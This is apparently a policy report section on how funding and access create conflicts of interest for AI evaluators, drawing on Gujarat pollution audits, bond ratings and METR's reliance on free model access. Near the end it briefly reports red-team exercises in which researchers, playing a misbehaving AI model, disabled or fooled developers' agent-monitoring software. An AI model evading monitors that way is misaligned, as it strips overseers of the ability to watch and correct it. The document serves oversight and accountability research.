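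Developers have also bargained over terms that affect evaluators' income. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that applied to whole organisations and not only to individual staff, a specialist evaluator could have only one embedded client at a time. This would protect trade secrets but make the evaluator more dependent on one developer.

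### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Developers also pay outsiders to write tests. In 2024 Anthropic announced a programme to fund third-party benchmarks of advanced capabilities (Digital Trends, *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*). Soon afterwards, problems arose with a mathematics benchmark because its funder wanted its role kept quiet.

Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of difficult and previously unseen mathematics problems, in November 2024. The paper didn't mention OpenAI's funding. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. At about the same time, some six weeks after first publishing the paper, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known who was paying.

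The arrangement drew wide criticism in January 2025. Epoch AI explained that its contract had barred it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and conceded that it should have pushed harder to be open with contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch AI said it was preparing a separate set of problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive.

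There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch AI adjusted anything to suit OpenAI. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it published a score of about 10%, far below the figure OpenAI had announced. The two results weren't directly comparable, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested and the set of problems had changed. Still, Epoch AI published a number that embarrassed its funder, though the funding was public by then and a flattering result would have drawn suspicion.

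FrontierMath doesn't test for dangerous capabilities, but the same secrecy clause in a safety contract would do more harm. When a financial tie is secret, readers can't take it into account when judging a finding, and fewer people look for signs of bias, which lowers *q*. An evaluator that follows AEF-1, the Forum's disclosure standard, couldn't accept such a clause today.

Scale AI is a similar case, because it sells data to the companies whose models it ranks. Bansal and Maini (2024) warn in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that such evaluators have financial conflicts of interest, and that their results can be biased even when they act in good faith. For example, if a firm writes both a model's training data and the test, the model may do well simply because the two are similar.

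### The case for developer-pays and the objections

Developers have more money to spend on testing than anyone else has so far offered. The European Commission's tender for outside help with testing was worth about €9 million, and Anthropic expects to invest more than that in embedded evaluation in an average month. If good evaluation needs hundreds of skilled people and many expensive test runs, a ban on developer funding could leave most of it undone.

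Contracts are also quick to arrange. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI had agreements with four organisations about two months later. A government would usually need longer just to approve a budget. However, while Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators, he points out that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides how much access to give.

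It also seems fair that the companies creating a risk, rather than taxpayers or charities, should pay to have it checked. That is a good argument for charging developers, but not for letting them choose the evaluator. Under a compulsory levy, the same companies would pay and someone else would choose.

Defenders can add that many professionals, such as company accountants, are honest about the clients who pay them. But accountants have detailed professional standards, licences that a regulator can withdraw, and courts that can make a negligent auditor pay. Embedded evaluators have little of this, and Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what they should see or how they should report it. Without standards, it is hard to prove that an evaluator did poor work, so both *q* and *L* are probably lower than for an accountant.

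Critics object most strongly to developers choosing their own evaluators. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Experts cited by Reuters worry that, without agreed standards or legislation, developers could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. These objections also apply to unpaid evaluators, since a developer can stop inviting them. Payment makes the problem worse, because an evaluator that loses a contract may also have to lay off the staff it hired for the work.

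Better contracts could reduce that risk. The Forum's letter calls for funding arrangements that make evaluators confident they will still be funded after an unflattering report. A developer could, for example, pay several years' fees in advance to a third party, which would release them on a fixed schedule whatever the evaluator found. This would lower *d* during the contract, though the evaluator would still think about renewal as the contract neared its end.

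No contract with an evaluation organisation can cover everything a developer might offer the organisation's staff. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1's check on employment misses pending job offers, and imagines a developer offering an evaluator four times his salary during an assessment. Barring evaluators from joining the developer for a year or two would help, but it would also make evaluation jobs less attractive in a field already short of skilled people.

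There is no publicly documented case of an AI evaluator softening a finding for money. The worry comes from how the contracts are structured and from experience in other industries, such as bond rating, where the companies that issue bonds pay for their own ratings. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because most contracts are confidential, Accenture's agreement is less than three months old, and the only sign of an evaluator's bias towards its client may be that it chose an easier test. The best evidence would come from paid and unpaid evaluators testing the same model for the same danger. OpenAI's pilots won't provide that comparison, because each evaluator is examining something different.

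## What changed when the payer changed: pollution audits in Gujarat and bond ratings

Nobody has compared paid and unpaid evaluators on the same AI model, but economists have made similar comparisons in other industries. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed the terms on which auditors checked factories for pollution, then sent other people to measure the pollution again. A few years after its main rival, one large bond-rating agency also began charging the companies it rated.

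### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court set up India's first system of outside environmental audits, because government inspections had failed to keep factories within the pollution limits. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the chimneys and waste water, and reported to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

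*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the rules' safeguards against conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the Board could strike off an auditor that filed inaccurate reports. But the plant still chose its auditor, and it could choose a more lenient one the next year.

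The prices of the audits suggest that auditors did little measuring. Plants reported paying about $480 for a year's audit. A proper audit cost roughly $800 at a textile plant, and most of the plants in the study made textiles. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. Everyone involved, including the Board, considered the reports unreliable, and the Board's review of them was mostly a formality. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the Board did nothing with them.

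### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board through the audits of 2009 and 2010. They studied all 473 plants that needed a private audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it. Every auditor received a flat $900 per audit from a central pool of money raised for the study, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and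 the least accurate quarter $700. The $350 gap between the highest and lowest rates was almost three-quarters of what plants had paid for an audit under the old system.

In the simple model of an evaluator's incentives, random assignment brings *d*, the loss of future business after a bad report, close to zero. The rechecks raise *q*, the chance that a false report is discovered. The bonus directly rewards accuracy, an incentive the model leaves out.

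Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the colleges' readings with the auditors'. Its first row counts readings of dust and soot in chimney smoke that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where an auditor might place an invented number to avoid attention.

| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: rechecks | New system: auditors | New system: rechecks |
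|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust and soot just below the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants, at or below the limit | about 85% | 56% | about 67% | about 62% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for dust and soot, while rechecks showed 59% over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. After subtracting any compliant readings reported as excessive, auditors hid about two-thirds of the excessive readings under the old system and about one in seven under the new one.

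In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked at plants under both systems. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants under the new system. Firms that knew how to measure pollution correctly did so when the terms rewarded it. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain a difference within the same firm. Higher income alone can't explain it either, because a firm could spend any extra money from the scheme on all its work.

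About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

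However, few additional plants came within the law. The share of readings at or below the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, because the Board's severe penalties fell mainly on them. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

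Because the four changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to payment. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would have worked alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants would keep looking for lenient ones. If the fee rose but nobody rechecked the readings, an auditor could keep the extra money and still invent the numbers.

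Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, suggest that rewards for accuracy and the risk of discovery both matter. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation against its earlier trend, with no such jump under the old system. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that rechecks could happen there too. The study does not isolate the effect of stopping plants from paying their auditors while keeping everything else the same.

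Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including some of the plants' spending on pollution control, and brought benefits of about $7,300 per plant. They call these numbers "far from definitive" because they depend on uncertain estimates of the harm pollution does.

### The reform after the experiment

According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development policy and supported this one, the Board approved changes to its audit system in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015 that cited the study. IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* lists three parts, which don't include the accuracy bonus: random assignment, fees that the plant can't negotiate, and random checks by independent technical staff.

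Under the statewide scheme, plants went back to paying for their audits. J-PAL says that each plant pays a fixed amount and that software has assigned the auditors since March 2015, so neither the plant nor an official can choose one. The plant pays but can't reward a lenient auditor with more work, and the same is true of a firm when Britain's financial regulator appoints its reviewer.

3ie, IGC and J-PAL were all involved in the research, so an outside view is useful. India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined 26 environmental audits from 2017 to 2019 in *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat. It found that the environmental auditors' chimney readings did not match those from the Board's inspections and from automatic monitors. Only six of the audits calculated a plant's total emissions to air, five of them incorrectly,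 and the Board had not asked the auditors for the missing figures. The public could not see the audit reports. The audit office concluded that these failings defeated "the very purpose" of the scheme.

That poor result doesn't show that random assignment failed. The 26 audits covered large sites such as power stations and refineries, whereas the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants, and readings taken on different days can differ even when auditors report honestly. The Board was also short of staff after the state abolished 223 of its 728 posts in 2018. Rechecks seem to be part of why the reform worked, and a regulator without enough staff to read audit reports will also struggle to recheck them.

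India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), now require auditors to be assigned to projects at random and bar them from having a financial interest in the company they audit. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also refer in two places to audits that a project's owner assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment and could let owners choose their own auditors again.

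### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and a rating grades how likely the borrower, called the issuer, is to repay it. A better rating lets the issuer pay less interest. The rating agencies Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P) once charged investors for their ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. In the four years between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

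Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used that gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy or safer bonds would have raised Moody's ratings too, so neither can explain why S&P caught up.

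Ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The increase lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. That saving implies a bond of about $50 million.

The pattern across bonds makes it less likely that S&P changed its methods in 1974 for a reason unrelated to who paid. In the published version of the study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) report that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that gave it a greater conflict of interest, either because it could expect a higher fee or because the bond was of lower quality. A general change of method would probably have affected other bonds too.

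The effect on bond ratings is much smaller than the effect in Gujarat, where auditors had been hiding most violations. Ratings are public, and a large agency has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues likewise expect reputation to discipline auditors better in markets with a few big firms, though they say it hasn't been enough in recent American history. A fifth of a rating category can still matter a great deal for a bond near the cutoff below which many investors can't buy.

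Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay, and concluded that neither way of paying produces better ratings. Among the issuer-paid agencies, S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate.

Their study compares separate companies, which differ in staff, data and experience as well as in who pays them, whereas Jiang and colleagues followed one company through the 1974 change in who paid it. Both results can be right, because charging issuers may push an agency towards generous ratings while a well-resourced agency with that bias still outperforms a small one without it. For anyone choosing an AI evaluator, skill could matter more than who pays the fee.

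### Investors as payers

Egan-Jones may also have improved its rivals' ratings. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to default risk, and changes in them carried more information. A likely reason is that a second opinion makes a lenient rating easier to spot. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when, so it may have picked ones that were about to attract more attention anyway.

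If Xia is right, the investor-paid rival has already reduced the bias in issuer-paid ratings, so comparing the agencies today understates the bias that issuer payment would cause on its own.

Since the big agencies began charging issuers in the 1970s, however, investor-paid agencies have not regained the market. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) uses a mathematical model to explain why. In the model, investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings, but too few investors pay for them because others can benefit from the information without buying it. Reports on AI safety have the same problem, since anyone can read a published finding for free and each reader has reason to hope that someone else will pay.

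Investors also have a stake in the result, since one who owns a bond gains from a high rating and one who has bet against it (a "short" position) gains from a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li asked graduate business students to act as rating analysts. All the students saw the output of a standard rating model. Those told that an important client of their agency owned the company's bonds or shares gave higher ratings than those told that the client had bet against the company. The bias was weaker when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating.

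The exercise used students rather than professional analysts, but professionals do face the same situation. In January 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, punished Egan-Jones for false statements in an application. Egan-Jones had said that it didn't know whether clients were betting for or against particular securities. Its staff did know some clients' positions, and on at least three occasions someone told Sean Egan, its founder and main analyst, about them. The SEC did not establish that Egan had adjusted a rating to suit a client.

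As a penalty, Egan-Jones lost the right to act as a registered rater of government debt and of asset-backed securities, which are built from pools of loans. It was still trying to win that right back in March 2026, when the SEC doubted that it had the money and managers to produce ratings "with integrity", according to Bloomberg's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). Egan-Jones (2026) announced that the SEC rejected the application on 12 August. *L*, the loss from being caught, is large for rating agencies because they need a registration that the regulator can withhold for more than a decade, whereas AI evaluators have no such registration.

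### The board that would have assigned raters

Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave high ratings to many securities built from risky mortgages, and many observers partly blamed the practice of having issuers pay for their own ratings. Senator Al Franken proposed that a public body choose which agency rated each new security of this kind. The issuer would have had no say in the choice, much as plants had no say in who audited them under Gujarat's new system.

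Congress put a weaker version into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a summary by the law firm Chapman and Cutler, the SEC had to study the idea and then set up the system unless it found that an alternative would better serve the public and investors. The Act also let the SEC decide which rules were necessary or appropriate.

The SEC published its report on 18 December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, it considered three options: a system for assigning agencies, changes to an existing rule that helps agencies publish ratings without being hired by the issuer, and new ways of paying agencies that would reward accuracy. The SEC chose none of them and recommended a roundtable of supporters and critics. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that staff wanted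 more research before the SEC decided. The SEC never set up the board, and issuers still choose their raters.

The Act gave the SEC so much discretion that the old system stayed in place when the agency failed to reach a decision. There was also little evidence at the time. Duflo and colleagues published their results the following year, and even then they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, had asked for help with the reform and had watched it work for two years before adopting it.

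If an assignment board for ratings had chosen agencies purely at random, it would have given as much work to weak agencies as to good ones. To favour accurate agencies, it would have had to wait for bonds to default, which can take years and is rare among highly rated bonds. In Gujarat, the colleges could tell within weeks whether an auditor's reading was plausible.

### Audits of factories in supply chains

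Large brands often send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, and either the brand or the factory pays. Short, Toffel and Hugill's *Monitoring global supply chains* analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it comes from many countries and industries. Auditors also reported fewer violations when their teams had less training or experience, and at factories they had visited before. AI evaluators that keep returning to the same developer may likewise report fewer problems.

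### What carries over to AI testing

In these cases, whoever paid the auditor or rating agency usually also chose it, so we can't isolate the effect of payment from any of them. Gujarat's regulators seem to have thought the choice mattered more, since their statewide scheme let plants keep paying their auditors but not choose them. An AI developer could likewise pay for its own testing while someone else chose the tester.

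The rechecks are much harder to copy for AI models. In Gujarat, auditors and recheckers used the same equipment and standard procedures, and a full year's audit cost under $1,000. Someone rechecking an AI assessment would need the same version of the model, often with its safeguards switched off, and only the developer can supply that. The cost would be bearable, though. If an assessment costs about $900,000, repeating one in five adds an average of $180,000 to each.

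Automated tests are the most like pollution readings because a second team can repeat them. If the developer keeps the version that was tested and the first evaluator shares its questions and settings, the second team can rerun the test and compare scores. This would catch invented scores, but it would not show that the first evaluator had chosen an easy test or given up too soon unless the second team also designed its own test.

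Rechecking works even less well for trials with people. The Boston laboratory trial was too imprecise to settle whether AI helped or hindered beginners, so two honest teams could easily reach opposite conclusions. A bonus like Gujarat's, paid for matching the second team's result, would mostly reward luck, and each recheck would cost almost $2 million.

Duflo and colleagues could also detect cheating because readings clustered just below the legal limit. Finding such a cluster takes hundreds of plants and a numerical limit. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and their thresholds for dangerous capabilities are often described in words rather than numbers. If an evaluator judged a few borderline cases generously each year, the results would show no detectable pattern.

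The small number of evaluators would also limit random assignment. More auditors wanted to join the Gujarat scheme than it had room for. A draw for a biology assessment of a frontier model might have only two or three qualified entrants, which is a problem for proposals to assign AI evaluators from a pool. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Longer assignments would save effort but give evaluators and developers more time to grow close.

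Better reports alone might change little. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the Board could cut off their electricity, while plants slightly over the limit had less to fear and carried on much as before. A developer that faces no penalty for a bad test result could also carry on as before.

Predicting whether a model will help someone cause a disaster is in some ways more like rating a bond than measuring smoke, because it requires judgement about a rare event that may be years away. In Xia's study, S&P's ratings seem to have improved once Egan-Jones, an agency with a different payer, covered the same companies. A government institute or a donor-funded group could provide a similar, modest remedy for AI by testing the same models as developer-paid evaluators and publishing its results. Egan-Jones didn't need a company's permission to rate it. A second AI evaluator can likewise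 test a released model as an ordinary customer, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased one.

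## No fee but free computing: METR

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is well placed to give a second opinion of this kind because donors rather than developers pay for its work. The non-profit began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a research charity, and split off at the end of 2023. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Much of that work requires models that aren't for sale, so although METR refuses developers' money, it accepts free use of their models and still partly depends on them.

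### Donors and the rule on gifts

METR names its main supporters on its website. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, provided METR's first large-scale funding. Other donors include people from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. Britain's AI Security Institute is also on the list. METR also has a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks, which METR says provides a small part of its income.

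Donors promised METR much more money in 2026. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its announcements, records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. That would cover almost nine years of spending at METR's 2025 rate, but it plans a larger programme of work and will presumably spend the money much faster.

METR has also become stricter about whose money it takes. METR said in an earlier fundraising post that it was open to gifts from developers' employees if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and these gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit was generous because employees often own shares in their employer, so people who would lose money if METR's findings hurt a developer could have supplied nearly half of METR's budget.

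Under its current rule, described in *Why donate?*, METR can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of" frontier AI company employees. The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy people often give through a fund that a charity legally owns but that pays out on their advice. On its face, the rule still allows gifts from former employees and outside investors, who may hold as many shares as current employees.

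### The tests for conflicts of interest

METR's general rule is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Much depends on how METR interprets "where possible", as a case from November 2026 shows. While METR was assessing Anthropic, one of its evaluators was discussing a job with the company, according to Bak-Coleman, who links to METR's own disclosures. METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question on the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist about whether any evaluator also worked for the developer. Disclosing the talks was better than keeping quiet, but taking the evaluator off the assessment would have removed the conflict. A possible salary is also a financial tie to Anthropic, even though the money would go to the evaluator and not to METR.

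Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Refusing fees goes a long way towards meeting the financial condition, but the operational one is harder for METR to meet because it uses its free tokens for "evaluations, research, and engineering", which covers much of its everyday work as well as its tests of the donor's models. In the fundraising post, METR said several developers gave it free access for research even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them.

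### What developers give instead of money

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR tokens and access to models. For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR used the most capable internal models at all of these companies except Amazon, along with private information about how the companies used those models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic went further in October by giving six METR staff company equipment, workspace in its offices, and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have.

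A developer can withdraw any of these gifts, but METR could replace some of them more easily than others.

| Gift | What it would cost to buy | Could METR replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for released models | List price | Yes, as an ordinary customer |
| Equipment and workspace | Ordinary office costs | Partly, but not inside the developer's secure systems |
| Use of unreleased models | No list price | No |
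| Internal tools and information | Not for sale | No |

METR doesn't publish the value of its free tokens, but one can guess at it from the cost of running long benchmarks. Ten passes through a demanding test set with GPT-6 Astra cost about $306,000 at list price, so testing 12 models a year at that scale would use about $3.7 million of tokens. Many of METR's tests are smaller. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. At GPT-6 Astra's average cost per run, one pass through 38 tasks would cost about $15,000.

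METR's computing is valuable enough that thieves have stolen some of it. In March 2026 they took a key to its account for public models and used up "a substantial amount of credits" (METR, 2026).

Unlike cash, tokens can't pay METR's salaries. But if METR would have bought the tokens anyway, getting them free leaves it more cash for salaries, so the gift is worth as much as the money it would have spent. Tokens that METR uses only because they are free are worth less to it than the list price.

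A reader of METR's accounts could easily miss the free computing it receives. American non-profits report their income to the tax authority on a form whose instructions exclude donated services and the free use of equipment or premises, and free use of a model is in effect a donated service. Audited accounts follow different rules and can include some such gifts at an estimated value. If a developer instead paid METR $300,000 and METR spent it on that developer's tokens, the same support would appear as income and break METR's rule against taking money from AI companies.

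### Whether the tokens could buy a kinder report

In the simple model of an evaluator's incentives, *V* is the value of what a developer might take away after an unwelcome finding. For METR, *V* includes the free tokens it gets from developers. Suppose one developer gives METR tokens worth $1 million a year, and reporting a serious fault cuts the chance of keeping them by 30 percentage points. Reporting the fault then costs METR $0.3 million on average.

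METR would lose much more if somebody caught it hiding the fault, because its donors pay for an independent evaluator. If discovery had a 10% chance of happening and would cost METR $30 million in future donations, hiding the fault would cost it $3 million on average. On these invented numbers, free tokens are worth far too little to give METR a financial reason to write a more favorable report.

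The answer changes once *V* includes the value of access. Donors support METR partly because it can see things that other outsiders can't. Suppose losing one developer's cooperation would also cost METR $14 million in future donations.

| | Tokens only | Tokens and access |
|---|---|---|
| What METR could lose (*V*) | $1 million | $15 million |
| Average cost of reporting (30% of *V*) | $0.3 million | $4.5 million |
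| Average cost of hiding (10% of $30 million) | $3 million | $3 million |

If we count access, METR has a financial reason to hide the fault. The $14 million is the weakest number in the example, and even its sign is uncertain, because donors might admire an evaluator that a developer had thrown out for honesty and give it more. METR could also lose something the example doesn't count, since people who joined it to prevent a disaster may care more about seeing the next AI model than about next year's budget.

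So far, METR doesn't seem to have lost access to Anthropic by criticizing it. In March 2026 a METR researcher published the results of three weeks spent inside the company, playing a misbehaving AI model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents, although METR concluded that current models would find this very hard. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates AI research. Anthropic planned changes to its report in response, and METR published both its original review and an updated one. Anthropic still let METR test Mythos 5 in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both before release, and then brought in the team of six.

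OpenAI has also invited outside groups to test its systems without pay. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. In October, METR published the results of another three-week exercise, in which one METR employee and one from the research group Redwood Research found new weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its own agents.

These cases add to the evidence that *d* is small for faults a developer can fix, but they provide little evidence about findings that would stop a profitable launch. They also exclude any test that METR didn't propose because it expected a refusal.

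The terms of access affect *q*, the chance that somebody discovers a softened finding. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what those categories cover. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers.

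METR had secured the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning, so *q* is low for that part of the work. The redactions were much lighter when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Lucas Sato of METR said they covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report, and that none affected the conclusions. Deeper access has let METR report more, but it has also increased the amount of evidence METR can't publish.

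### The critics' case

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access and named METR as an example. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. A few days later the blogger SE Gyges (2026) flatly answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

Tokens are the main product that developers sell, so Gyges sees little difference between accepting them and accepting cash. Gyges says METR could make many millions of dollars by reselling its tokens, but adds that it would never do so. Given the estimate of $3.7 million for 12 thorough assessments, "millions" is plausible, but "many millions" may be too high. Gyges also traces some of METR's donations back to investors in Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that evaluators have come under attack for close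 ties to effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much of the money for AI safety.

Gyges also complains that METR is much smaller and less powerful than Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also lacks the legal authority of a bank supervisor, so Anthropic can tell METR's staff to leave. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

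The complaint about size is convincing if METR's job is to verify that Anthropic keeps all its safety commitments, which is close to what Amodei described, because six people can't watch a company of thousands. They can still answer narrower questions, as one researcher did in three weeks with the monitoring software. The point about power seems stronger, because better funding wouldn't solve it. Anthropic has since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Having no evaluator would now be more awkward, but Anthropic could drop METR and keep its pledge by relying on Accenture, which it pays.

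METR conceded in its fundraising post that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example. It argues that independent funding lets it choose its own research and helps keep that research accurate. That can be true even if free access creates a conflicting incentive, because refusing fees means that METR can pay its staff regardless of what a developer thinks of their report.

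Gyges treats independence as something an evaluator either has or lacks, and by that standard METR isn't independent. But METR depends less on Anthropic than a paid contractor with the same access would, and Anthropic doesn't currently offer that access to anyone with no ties to it.

### Free access for academics and governments

Developers also give free tokens to university researchers, usually for models that are already on sale. A university normally pays its professors whether or not a company likes their results, so losing the tokens may end a project but rarely puts anyone out of work. OpenAI could have cut off Masakhane's free credits partway through its benchmark, but Masakhane had no access to unreleased models for OpenAI to withdraw. An academic who loses free tokens can also seek a grant to buy more.

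Government institutes test some models before release, so they need more from developers than universities do. Legislatures pay the institutes' staff, and a government can respond if a developer stops cooperating, because it can pass laws and is often a large customer. METR needs the same early access but has no more power to insist on it than a university does. Its main recourse is publicity. If Anthropic cut off METR's access after a harsh report, METR could say so publicly, and journalists would ask why.

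### What refusing fees costs

Refusing fees has limited how quickly METR can grow. METR wrote in its fundraising post that a shortage of excellent new staff was the main limit on its work, and that fundraising limited its hiring. Its *Careers* page now advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which donors have to cover.

The 2026 commitments have eased the problem. At $300,000 per person-year, $71 million would pay about 35 people for almost seven years if there were no other expenses. But donations can fall after a good year, and donors can be as free as clients to stop paying.

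At the same rate, the six people at Anthropic cost METR's donors about $1.8 million a year, so charity is paying to check one of the world's most valuable companies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as evaluators in larger, better-established industries are. A charity that charges no fee may also weaken the case for a compulsory levy, because developers can say they already get outside scrutiny.

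METR could not do some of its projects without a developer's goodwill, however much its donors gave. In the early test of Mythos 5, for example, the model did so well on the 38 tasks that METR couldn't use them to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded that the model was probably a normal step forward, based partly on background trends and partly on a small amount of further evidence that Anthropic chose to share, which no number of tokens could have replaced.

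### Ways to reduce the dependence

METR could start by publishing the list-price value of the tokens it gets from each developer. MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers, already does this for a gift from OpenAI. Readers could then apply the limits that other professions place on income from a single client. METR spent $8.2 million in cash in 2025. If it spent the same amount in a year when it received $3.7 million of free tokens, including $1 million from one developer, that developer would supply about 8% of its total resources. That is below the usual limits of 10% or 15%, but all the free tokens together would make up 31%. Publishing the real figures would be useful because they could be quite different from these.

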